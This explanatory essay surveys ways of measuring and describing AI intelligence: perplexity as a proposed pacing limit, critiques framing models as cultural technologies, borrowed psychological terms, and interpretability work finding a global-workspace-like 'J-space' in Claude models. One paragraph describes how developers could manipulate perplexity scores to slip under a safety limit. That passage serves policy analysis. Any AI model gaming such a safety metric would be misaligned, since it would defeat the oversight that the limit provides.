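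SuperARC also has the reference-machine problem, which is worse for short sequences. A translator of a few hundred bits makes little difference to which description is shortest when the data run to millions of digits, but it can be longer than every program in the comparison when the data are 12 digits long. Whether one short sequence counts as simpler than another can then depend mostly on the language, so the test is less neutral than it appears.

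### How well a model predicts text

Compression is easier to measure on ordinary text. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, a good code needs one bit to record that token, and if it gives 1/8, the code needs three. Better predictions therefore produce a shorter file. Language models compute these probabilities at every forward pass, so researchers only need a text that the model hasn't seen.

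The standard measure is *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big).$$

Take the sentence "She put the kettle on", and suppose that after "She" a model gives the four remaining words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is

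$$0.01^{-1/4} \approx 3.16.$$

On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between about three equally likely words. A better model might give "put" a probability of 0.2 and "kettle" 0.5, which lowers the perplexity to 2.24. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called log-perplexity or *loss*, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

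OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki in November 2026, proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki argues that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, creates the model's abilities. Later methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers, mostly bring those abilities out. Benchmarks for the abilities brought out this way quickly stop being useful. Those from GPT-3's time were largely useless by GPT-4, while perplexity has kept falling and is still a meaningful measure.

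Pachocki supports this with OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought well. Below 0.8, models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems in quick succession. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

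The admission matters for perplexity as a measure of intelligence. A log-perplexity of 0.69 shows that a model will predict text better than its predecessors, but nobody can yet deduce from the number what else it will do. The correlation between scores and abilities was also observed in one company's models, which all improved in many other ways over the same years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, rightly asks how much of the correlation comes from everything getting better at once. He also points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's time horizons grew many times over in that period, so most of the progress must have come from something other than better prediction of text.

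### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

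| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. A stronger objection to limiting models by perplexity is that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a lower capability score, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but different capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

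Perplexity misses this because it scores the prediction a model makes in one forward pass, before it has written any reasoning. A reasoning model can run thousands of passes on a problem, but none of that work improves its prediction of the next token in somebody else's text. Pachocki lists this weakness too, and agrees that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities. The two scientists therefore agree about the facts but disagree about whether to measure what a model could become or what the finished system can do.

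Kaplan's alternative also depends on human choices. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation that created the index, explains that the index uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The score doesn't rank models against people, but people chose which benchmarks to include. Because the general factor among models is so strong, that choice probably matters little for large differences, such as the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, and more for small ones.

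Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to every token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none. The danger is smaller in research, because a company that only wants to track its own progress has no reason to make a model look worse.

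Honest scores can also mislead, because they depend on how software cuts the text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Their perplexities are 2.23 and 2.72, but the total loss is 20 for both, so both would compress the passage to the same size. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure, called bits per byte, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, directly with OpenAI's, because MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text.

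The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the minimum for OpenAI's text is 0.6, a model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.2, it has removed a sixth. Equal drops in loss are therefore not equal improvements, and Pachocki expects small drops near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

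The choice of text also affects the measurement. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, and Pachocki acknowledges that this is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. On general text, a model does well by predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If most web pages say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a good predictor will assign a high probability to the next page saying so too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

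Perplexity makes no comparison with human performance, but it is much less universal than the measure Legg and Hutter proposed. It suits systems trained to predict text, and it tests them on that same task. A chess program has no perplexity on a page of English, and a highly intelligent machine that had never been exposed to English would score very badly.

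## The view that no new science of mind is needed

Every test of an AI system, with or without a human comparison, assumes that the system has abilities of its own. Some researchers reject this assumption because they think a language model is more like a library or a market than a mind. Others object to describing any artefact in psychological terms. Someone who accepts the comparison with minds may still see no need for new concepts, believing either that machines only do familiar things faster or that they resemble people more than critics admit.

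### A way of passing on what people know

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or Internet search, lets people use what others have learned. A social technology, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election, coordinates people by condensing a lot of information into a simple form. For example, if frost ruins the coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less without knowing about the frost. Nobody supposes that the market understands frost, although the price reflects the harvest while leaving out nearly all the detail.

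They argue that language models do something similar with text. Training condenses an enormous amount of writing into statistical patterns, which users can then draw on to summarise, rearrange and combine what people wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

The argument also depends on a premise about minds. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and form new goals. They think that large models are fundamentally different and that more data and computing power won't change this.

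Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, divides learning into imitation, which acquires what others know, and innovation, which discovers something new. A child without a compass who draws a circle by tracing the bottom of a cup is innovating in a small way. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, which Gopnik coauthored, compared how models and children discover new tools and causal relationships. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she called four-year-olds "incredibly good" at thinking of something new and large models "terrible". She compared the models to stone soup, after the folktale in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and the villagers supply the ingredients. She tells the story again in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

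If this view is right, the social sciences offer better questions about AI than psychology does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi ask what a summary leaves out and who gains from the omission. One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where a few broad grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, and Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining what AI summaries do to them.

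They also predict that models will do worst on rare or new cases, because training rewards good average performance. Suppose that 99% of the letters to a government office describe familiar problems. A program that handles 99% of those correctly but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones is right 98.2% of the time. A program that handles 95% of both kinds scores lower, though it is much better at noticing a problem the officials have never heard of. McCoy and colleagues made a similar prediction from the way models learn to predict text, and their cipher experiments support it. Failures on rare cases therefore don't favour sociology over psychology.

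Gopnik has said she would change her mind if a system explored the external world by itself and revised its views in response. AI agents already do this on a small scale when they run a program, read the error message and try something else. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved with an adapted setup, also require exploration. These are artificial worlds, and a model's weights don't normally change as it explores them, so the results fall short of Gopnik's condition. But they come much closer than anything available in March 2025, when Farrell and colleagues judged all such systems to be very far from these human capacities.

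The best reply to the cultural-technology view is that the source of a system's knowledge doesn't settle what the system can do with it. People also learn most of what they know from others. And a theory of markets or libraries can't explain why GPT-4 decoded text far better when the letters were shifted by one place than by two. Researchers have to study how the model itself works to explain that. The view is persuasive about where a model's knowledge comes from and how the model may affect people, but it gives little reason to stop investigating the model's abilities.

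### Words borrowed from psychology

The linguist Emily Bender and her coauthors called language models "stochastic parrots". *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criticism as the claim that a model produces statistically likely text without understanding or reasoning. If that is correct, words such as "understand" do not accurately describe what a model does.

"Hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, is a borrowed term that can mislead. In people it means perceiving something that isn't there, but a model that produces a false reference hasn't perceived anything. It produces false references by the same process as real ones, so anyone who takes the word literally may look for a malfunction when the system is working normally.

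In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, takes the objection further. Guest defines AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human mental work, so even an abacus or an alarm clock can count. Guest then asks whether the relationship enhances people's own abilities, replaces some of their work harmlessly or displaces a skill. An adult who can already do arithmetic loses little by using a calculator, but a child who relies on one may never learn to add. In this scheme, psychology studies the people who use the machine.

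Guest also argues that giving psychological tests to a model assumes what the tests are supposed to show. A memory test is informative about people because psychologists have evidence about how human memory works. Reporting a model's score as its "memory" assumes that the model has something comparable. GPT-4's mix of scores on the Hendrycks test would be very odd in a person, which is one reason to doubt that assumption.

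The objection would be weaker if cognitive terms led researchers to discoveries they would otherwise have missed. *Anchoring*, people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first number they see, may be such a term. Tremblay and colleagues describe an experiment in which models including GPT-4 and Claude made different financial forecasts depending on whether they first saw a high or a low number. Telling the models to avoid the bias helped only a little. The effect may have a simpler explanation, since numbers in the same passage of text are often similar, but researchers knew to look for it because of the psychological term.

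Defenders of cognitive vocabulary can also define their words by what a system does. Physicists define work as force multiplied by distance, without implying that a falling stone makes an effort. Burnell and colleagues similarly define memory by what a system retains. Such definitions answer the charge of begging the question, provided that researchers keep to them. But readers who know only the everyday meanings may still misunderstand, and on this point Guest and Bender have the stronger case.

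Guest's own classification is less convincing. Guest counts using a language model for essay writing as harmful displacement, without distinguishing between users. But an adult who writes well and asks a model to check a draft is in much the same position as the adult with the calculator.

### What a new proof changes

By 2026, language models had begun to solve mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, as Nautilus and Pachocki both reported.

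Nobody knew the solutions beforehand, so these results refute the claim that large models can only pass on what people already know. Farrell and colleagues made a somewhat weaker claim. They expected models to help find patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see, and a proof that combines known techniques in a new way fits that expectation. But mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, so if such a proof is mere recombination when a machine produces it, then much human mathematics is mere recombination too.

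The proofs also bear on the claim by Farrell and colleagues that models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply sample text. One wrong step can ruin a proof. If a proof has 500 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than one in a hundred. With 99.99% reliability per step, it rises to about 95%. A system that regularly produces long, correct proofs must therefore either make very few errors or have some way to catch them. The model might catch them itself by rereading its chain of thought, or a proof-checking program might reject the failed attempts. A finished proof doesn't show which of these happened. It shows that the whole arrangement of model and checker can distinguish true from false in mathematics, but not how much of that ability belongs to the model.

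Guest compares current AI to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a person hidden inside, and argues that hidden workers do much of what looks automatic. But a hidden worker cannot have supplied a proof that nobody had found. Guest's concerns about credit and exploitation still apply, because people wrote the training text and rated the model's answers. The concern about lost skills also remains, since a student who hands in a model's proof may learn nothing from it.

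The proofs also don't contradict Gopnik's claim about exploring the world, because a system can find a proof without observing the world or choosing the problem. Nor do they show whether "understanding" is the right word for what the model does. Farrell and Shalizi write about the social effects of language models and deliberately say little about scientific uses of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold. Their argument about bureaucracies would be just as strong if models were excellent mathematicians.

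### Better equipment for the same operations

Another argument is that machines solve problems intelligently, but not in a new way. People who predict superintelligence tend to point to speed, memory, instant copying and self-improvement. But a machine that compares a million options may be doing what a person does with ten, just as a crane does the same thing as a person when it lifts a heavier load. If so, the dangers are also familiar, because they are ordinary mistakes made faster and on a larger scale.

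Computer science offers this argument some support. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that one fairly simple machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and storage. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same by following the rules. Running a language model with 100 billion weights takes roughly two arithmetical operations per weight for each token. At one operation a second, a single token would take

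$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 6{,}300\ \text{years}.$$

A patient schoolchild with enough time could do all of the model's arithmetic, and could write out a proof this way without understanding any of it. If two systems have the same kind of intelligence whenever one could imitate the other given unlimited time, then every computer has the same kind of intelligence as every person who can follow rules. No discovery about a computer could count against this form of the argument.

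To make the claim testable, we need a criterion that some machines could fail. We can reasonably say that a machine differs from people only in quantity if a theory that describes people also describes the machine after we change only the numbers in the theory. If the theory needs new parts, the difference is one of kind.

Speed alone is a difference of quantity, so the same theory applies with different numbers. Suppose a machine in the two-task experiment also chooses one response at a time but does everything 1,000 times faster than a person. When both signals arrive together, its second response is still delayed, but by 0.2 milliseconds instead of 200.

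Copying is a difference in kind between AI models and people. A theory of teaching might include the length of a lesson and the share of it that pupils remember. We could set the length to one second and the share to 100%, but the theory would still describe pupils with different histories, who make different mistakes. Copies of a model start with the same history and weaknesses, so a researcher who tests 30 copies mostly learns about one model, not about 30 individuals as a teacher would from testing 30 pupils. The theory therefore needs a new account of what counts as an individual, even if the copies perform no better together than one would alone.

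Defenders of the better-equipment view can reply that other fields already have suitable concepts. A carmaker that finds a design fault in one car recalls every car of that model, and nobody needs a new science to understand why. This strong reply suggests that some of the concepts for machine cognition will come from engineering, but it also means that psychology's existing concepts are not enough.

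### More alike than critics assume

Tremblay and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Guest and Bender. They argue that human and machine cognition are very similar, which would mean that psychology's concepts apply to AI with little change. They draw on 363 articles to compare people and AI systems in learning, pattern recognition, vision, multitasking, memory and reasoning.

Much of Tremblay and colleagues' argument is about people. They say that critics of AI often compare it with an idealised human who reasons logically. If no police dogs are vicious and some highly trained dogs are, then some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, but most people reject this conclusion because it conflicts with their beliefs about police dogs. Human memory is also less reliable than it seems. In a classic experiment, people who watched a film of a car accident gave different speed estimates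 depending on whether the question said that the cars "hit" or "smashed into" each other. Tremblay and colleagues compare such errors with a model's tendency to cite nonexistent papers with believable titles. They think any memory that works by association is prone to such mistakes.

Citing 363 articles makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because many of them are only about people or only about machines, and the reviewers often made the comparison themselves. Tremblay and colleagues also say that their goal was to support the case for similarity, and they used a narrative review, which is less systematic than some other methods. They make a good case that the two kinds of cognition have parallels in many areas, but they don't show how close the parallels are. Some are very loose, such as adapting through feedback, which thermostats also do.

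One of their examples shows why closeness matters. In a well-known puzzle, people read a description of a woman named Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many choose the second because the description suggests a feminist, but every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

$$P(\text{teller and feminist}) \le P(\text{teller}).$$

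GPT-4 answered the Linda problem correctly, but its performance dropped significantly when researchers changed "Linda" to "Bob" and kept the logic the same. The description misleads people, while GPT-4 seems to have depended on the puzzle's familiar wording. A person and a model can thus make the same mistake for different reasons, and a remedy that helps one may not help the other. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and results from Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be closer to people in this respect.

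Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge several differences between AI systems and people. AI systems lack the bodily experience through which people learn what words mean. An error in an AI system recurs in every copy and can affect millions of decisions at once, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. AI systems can also process several streams of information in parallel without the same bottlenecks as people, though they slow down when they run short of memory or processing capacity. That slowdown is different from the bottleneck created by a single stage that chooses one response at a time, which a language model could have even with plenty of hardware. Observing that the model handles many inputs at once does not rule out such a stage.

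## Whether language models have a bottleneck like human attention

When people do two tasks at once, their second response is delayed, apparently because some stage of thought chooses only one response at a time. A language model might have a similar stage in its middle layers. Timing its answers would not reveal one, because the model runs through the same number of layers for every token. But researchers can read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic used this access to look for a structure described by a well-known theory of the human mind.

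### A shared store in the mind

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the fact that people do not notice most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a person reading a sentence. Their brain controls their breathing and turns lines on a screen into words without their noticing, but they can describe an image that comes to mind or plan a shopping trip.

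According to the theory, specialised processes do the brain's unnoticed work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. The brain also has a *global workspace*, a small shared store that broadcasts its contents to all these processes. A driver on a familiar road hardly thinks about steering, but if they see a sign that the bridge ahead is closed, that information has to reach memory, planning and speech as well.

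Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuron-based version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they describe two signs of a workspace in people. The first is limited capacity. They hold that the workspace can handle only one representation at a time, which would explain the delay in the two-task experiments and why people who are busy watching something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

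The other sign is *ignition*. If a picture flashes too briefly for a person to notice, activity rises in a few specialised brain areas and then dies away. If the person does notice it, activity jumps about 250 milliseconds after the flash, spreads widely and sustains itself. At the threshold of visibility, the same flash sometimes produces the small response and sometimes the large one, with seemingly nothing in between.

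Global workspace theory has several rivals, and the evidence for each depends partly on who collects it. Mudrik (2025) cites Yaron and colleagues (2022), who could predict from an experiment's methods which theory it would support, regardless of the results. It is therefore safer to use the workspace as a source of tests than to treat it as an established fact about the brain.

### How the Jacobian lens works

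*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models. People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so the researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words.

Researchers treat a token's vector at any layer as a sum of *directions*, some of which stand for concepts. The team's tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary. It works out how the model's last layer would respond to a slight change in a vector at some earlier layer:

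$$J_\ell = \text{average of}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer vector for the same token or any later one. The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the layer-$\ell$ vector. The average covers many positions in 1,000 samples of text. Every model also has a table, $W_U$, that turns a final vector into a score for each token. Multiplying $W_U$ by the averaged Jacobian gives one row per token, and the row for "spider" is the direction that makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later.

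Averaging across contexts separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect specific to one context. Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three contexts. A nudge in another direction raises it by 6 in the first context but lowers it by 3 in each of the others. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction counts as a general readiness to say "spider".

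The *J-space* consists of all sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. Its contents often appear in neither the question nor the answer. For example, given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 without writing out any steps. In the lens, 21 reaches the top of the list roughly 70% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

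The lens can only show a concept as a single token, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word could appear in the lens without affecting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by editing the vectors in the middle of a forward pass. If a vector contained five units of "spider" and one of "ant", they changed it to one of "spider" and five of "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it wrote 6.

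Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer for the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to have found the animal first and the number of legs afterwards, which makes it less likely that the swaps worked because the "spider" direction already contained some "8".

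The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is the best evidence that the J-space is a route for silent reasoning, since swapping the larger part could have had as large an effect.

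A workspace should also make one item available to many processes. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable across 16 kinds of question, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

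Some processing doesn't need the J-space. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had a second source of information about the language that the swap didn't affect.

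Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters it has used. No count appeared in the J-space while the model did this, but the count appeared when the researchers asked the model for it. In the same way, a person can walk downstairs without counting the steps, but can count them on request.

### What a model loses without the J-space

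In a broader test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks while removing the ten most active word directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to write, so that the test would affect reasoning more than output.

| Effect of removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging whether a text is positive or negative; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
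| Large | Decoding a shift cipher; completing analogies; summarising; trivia; two-step factual questions; translating; writing a sonnet |
| Much smaller with written reasoning than without | School mathematics problems, done both ways |

On the seven tasks in the middle row, the damaged Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5. On a separate set of two-step questions, the heaviest removal lowered its score from nearly perfect to nearly zero. How hard a task is for people doesn't predict the effect, because the damaged model still did well on exam questions but got worse at translation. The tasks it still did well mostly require recognising or classifying something already in the text.

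Gurnee and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to where the model keeps its intermediate values. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 silently has to carry 340 and 68 inside its vectors, but with a chain of thought it depends less on the J-space to hold them. The explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by blanking out the written values and checking whether the advantage disappears. If it is right, the size of the J-space limits what a model can work out silently much more than what it can work out in writing.

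### How much the J-space holds

A store that many tasks need is a bottleneck only if it is too small for all of them. To measure the size of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each token's vector by adding word directions one at a time, until another one helped no more than a random direction would. They found a median of about 25 active word directions in the middle layers. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

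A single idea can take up several of the 25 directions. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The team therefore had the model read lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of those words were among the top 25 in the lens.

When the listed words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma, counting all layers of the workspace band. That number stayed flat as the list went on, and older words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category, which made the individual words appear too. Dehaene and Naccache therefore estimated the capacity at one or two coherent ideas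 per layer and about six across all layers.

This is close to the three or four chunks that people can hold in working memory, especially since a whole category seems to count as one item in both cases. But a memory test measures the most a person can hold when trying, while the list experiment counted what was active as the model read. The true number could also be higher, because the method misses concepts longer than one token.

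The contents of the J-space change abruptly when the topic changes. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour pushed out most of the animals. Within a category, words persisted long after the model had read them, so the passage of tokens alone doesn't clear the J-space.

### Sharp switching on ambiguous input

To look for ignition, the team gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. They did this by mixing two input vectors:

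$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for two country names and $\alpha$ is the share of the first. They put such mixtures into sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

In the early layers, the model's response was roughly proportional to the mixture, so a blend with 30% of France was about 30% of the way from the other country to France. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the response switched sharply between nearly all one country and nearly all the other. This is also where readable content first appears in the J-space. The main measurement didn't use the lens, so the switch isn't an artefact of the lens. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the response to each sentence was still mostly one country or the other, similar to how brain responses split at the threshold of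 visibility.

The resemblance to ignition is limited. The part of the vector outside the J-space also came to favour one country, though somewhat later, so sharp switching isn't unique to the workspace. The experiment also tested a choice between two readings of one word, whereas ignition in people involves unrelated things competing for a limited resource, with one keeping another out. Dehaene and Naccache say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They suggest showing a model images at different contrasts to see whether the J-space responds suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

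### Two tasks at once

An appendix to the paper describes the closest equivalent to the human two-task experiment. The model copied a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, either citrus fruits and farm animals or citrus fruits and the value of $3^2 - 2$. The researchers took the tokens where one of the two was among the top ten words in the lens and measured how often the other was too. The control is how often this would happen if the two appeared independently.

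| What the model concentrated on | Both present at one token | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts hardly affected each other. A calculation and a concept mostly appeared at different tokens of the copied sentence. In one example, the fruit appeared at the "ook" of "crookedly" and the answer, seven, at "on". The calculation was affected more than the concept. Its answer came near the top of the lens somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only extra task, and in 72% when it was paired with a concept. These rates measure only whether the answer appeared in the lens, since the model never had to state it.

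This is interference, but it is milder than in people and takes a different form. A person can delay the second task, but a model can't spend longer on a token, so a calculation that doesn't fit has to be done at another token or fail. If the two tasks take turns, a shorter sentence to copy should make the losses larger, just as a shorter gap between signals makes the delay longer in people, but Gurnee and colleagues report no such test.

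### One store for each token

All of these limits apply to a single token position. A person has one workspace, as far as anyone knows, but a language model has a separate J-space at every token, and while it reads it can fill thousands of them at the same time. A thousand clerks with tiny desks can still process a thousand forms at once. If each position holds about six ideas, the 130,000 tokens of a novel have room for

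$$130{,}000 \times 6 = 780{,}000$$

ideas, though a great many would be repeats.

The J-space is therefore compatible with parallel reading, and the evidence for it doesn't show that language models have a serial bottleneck in the human sense. When a model reads, no token has to wait for it to process another. Xie and Alanwar's claim that machines lack the serial stage of human thought fits reading well, but it is too strong for silent reasoning at a single position, where a calculation and an unrelated concept interfere with each other.

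Writing is more restricted. Each new position can draw on what earlier positions worked out, but a layer can only use results from layers below it. Something that the model works out in its last layers can get back to its first layers only as a written token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6\ \text{bits},$$

far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can hold. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a significant bandwidth constraint". It comes from the design of the transformer, and it would exist even if the J-space did not.

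Content does pass between the separate stores. The team found that a few attention heads, the parts of the model that carry out transformer attention, specialise in copying J-space content from one token to later ones. In one experiment, they planted a concept at the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no such drop.

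It is still unclear whether the J-space is one structure. Some commentators invited by Anthropic accept that certain representations are privileged but want more evidence that they form a unified stream. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction might influence the output by separate routes, and the lens would pick up both because it selects whatever tends to affect later words. The specialised heads and the interference between tasks are both evidence against separate routes, but neither is strong enough to rule them out.

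### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Dehaene and Naccache find many parallels between the J-space and the human workspace. Both hold a small selection of what the system represents, make it available for report and many other uses, and are not involved in routine processing. They find it especially interesting that the J-space emerged from training rather than by design. They have a stake in a result that supports their own theory, and some of the later experiments came out of their discussions with Anthropic, but they also identify specific differences between the two.

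The most important difference is that a transformer has no loops within a forward pass. A brain can keep a thought going by circulating activity among its regions, without new input or having to put the thought into words. Dehaene and Naccache mention two partial substitutes in a transformer. Successive layers can perform some of the steps that a brain would perform over successive moments, as when 21 becomes 42 and then 49. A model that reads back its own output also has a kind of loop, although it runs through written tokens.

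The other large difference is memory. Human working memory fades within seconds, so what leaves the workspace is often lost. A language model can still access all earlier tokens at once, so it can look up an animal that a colour has displaced from the J-space. The J-space therefore limits what a model is actively using much more than what it can remember.

The human workspace probably also relies on particular neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with the rest of the model. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could do the same job.

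They propose that researchers give models the tests that psychologists use on people, including patients. One test uses sequences of sounds such as AAAAB. After four As, a listener who goes by the most recent sounds expects another A, but one who has grasped the whole pattern expects a B. The brain registers the simple regularity even in sleep and coma, but detecting the overall pattern seems to require consciousness.

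Another test concerns gaps in time. Animals and people can unconsciously learn to associate two signals that overlap, but apparently not two signals separated by a second or two. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a version for Claude in which every list that begins with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space did more damage when many words separated the two, and none when they were adjacent. The model may have trouble working out which earlier word matters. It can't have forgotten the first word, as a person might, because that word remains in the input.

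A third test measured deliberate avoidance. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected naming, but it made the model fail to avoid France about five times as often. The model seems to need an active representation of the word to avoid it. This result comes from 63 items on which the intact model did both tasks well, and it is one of the closer parallels with human self-control.

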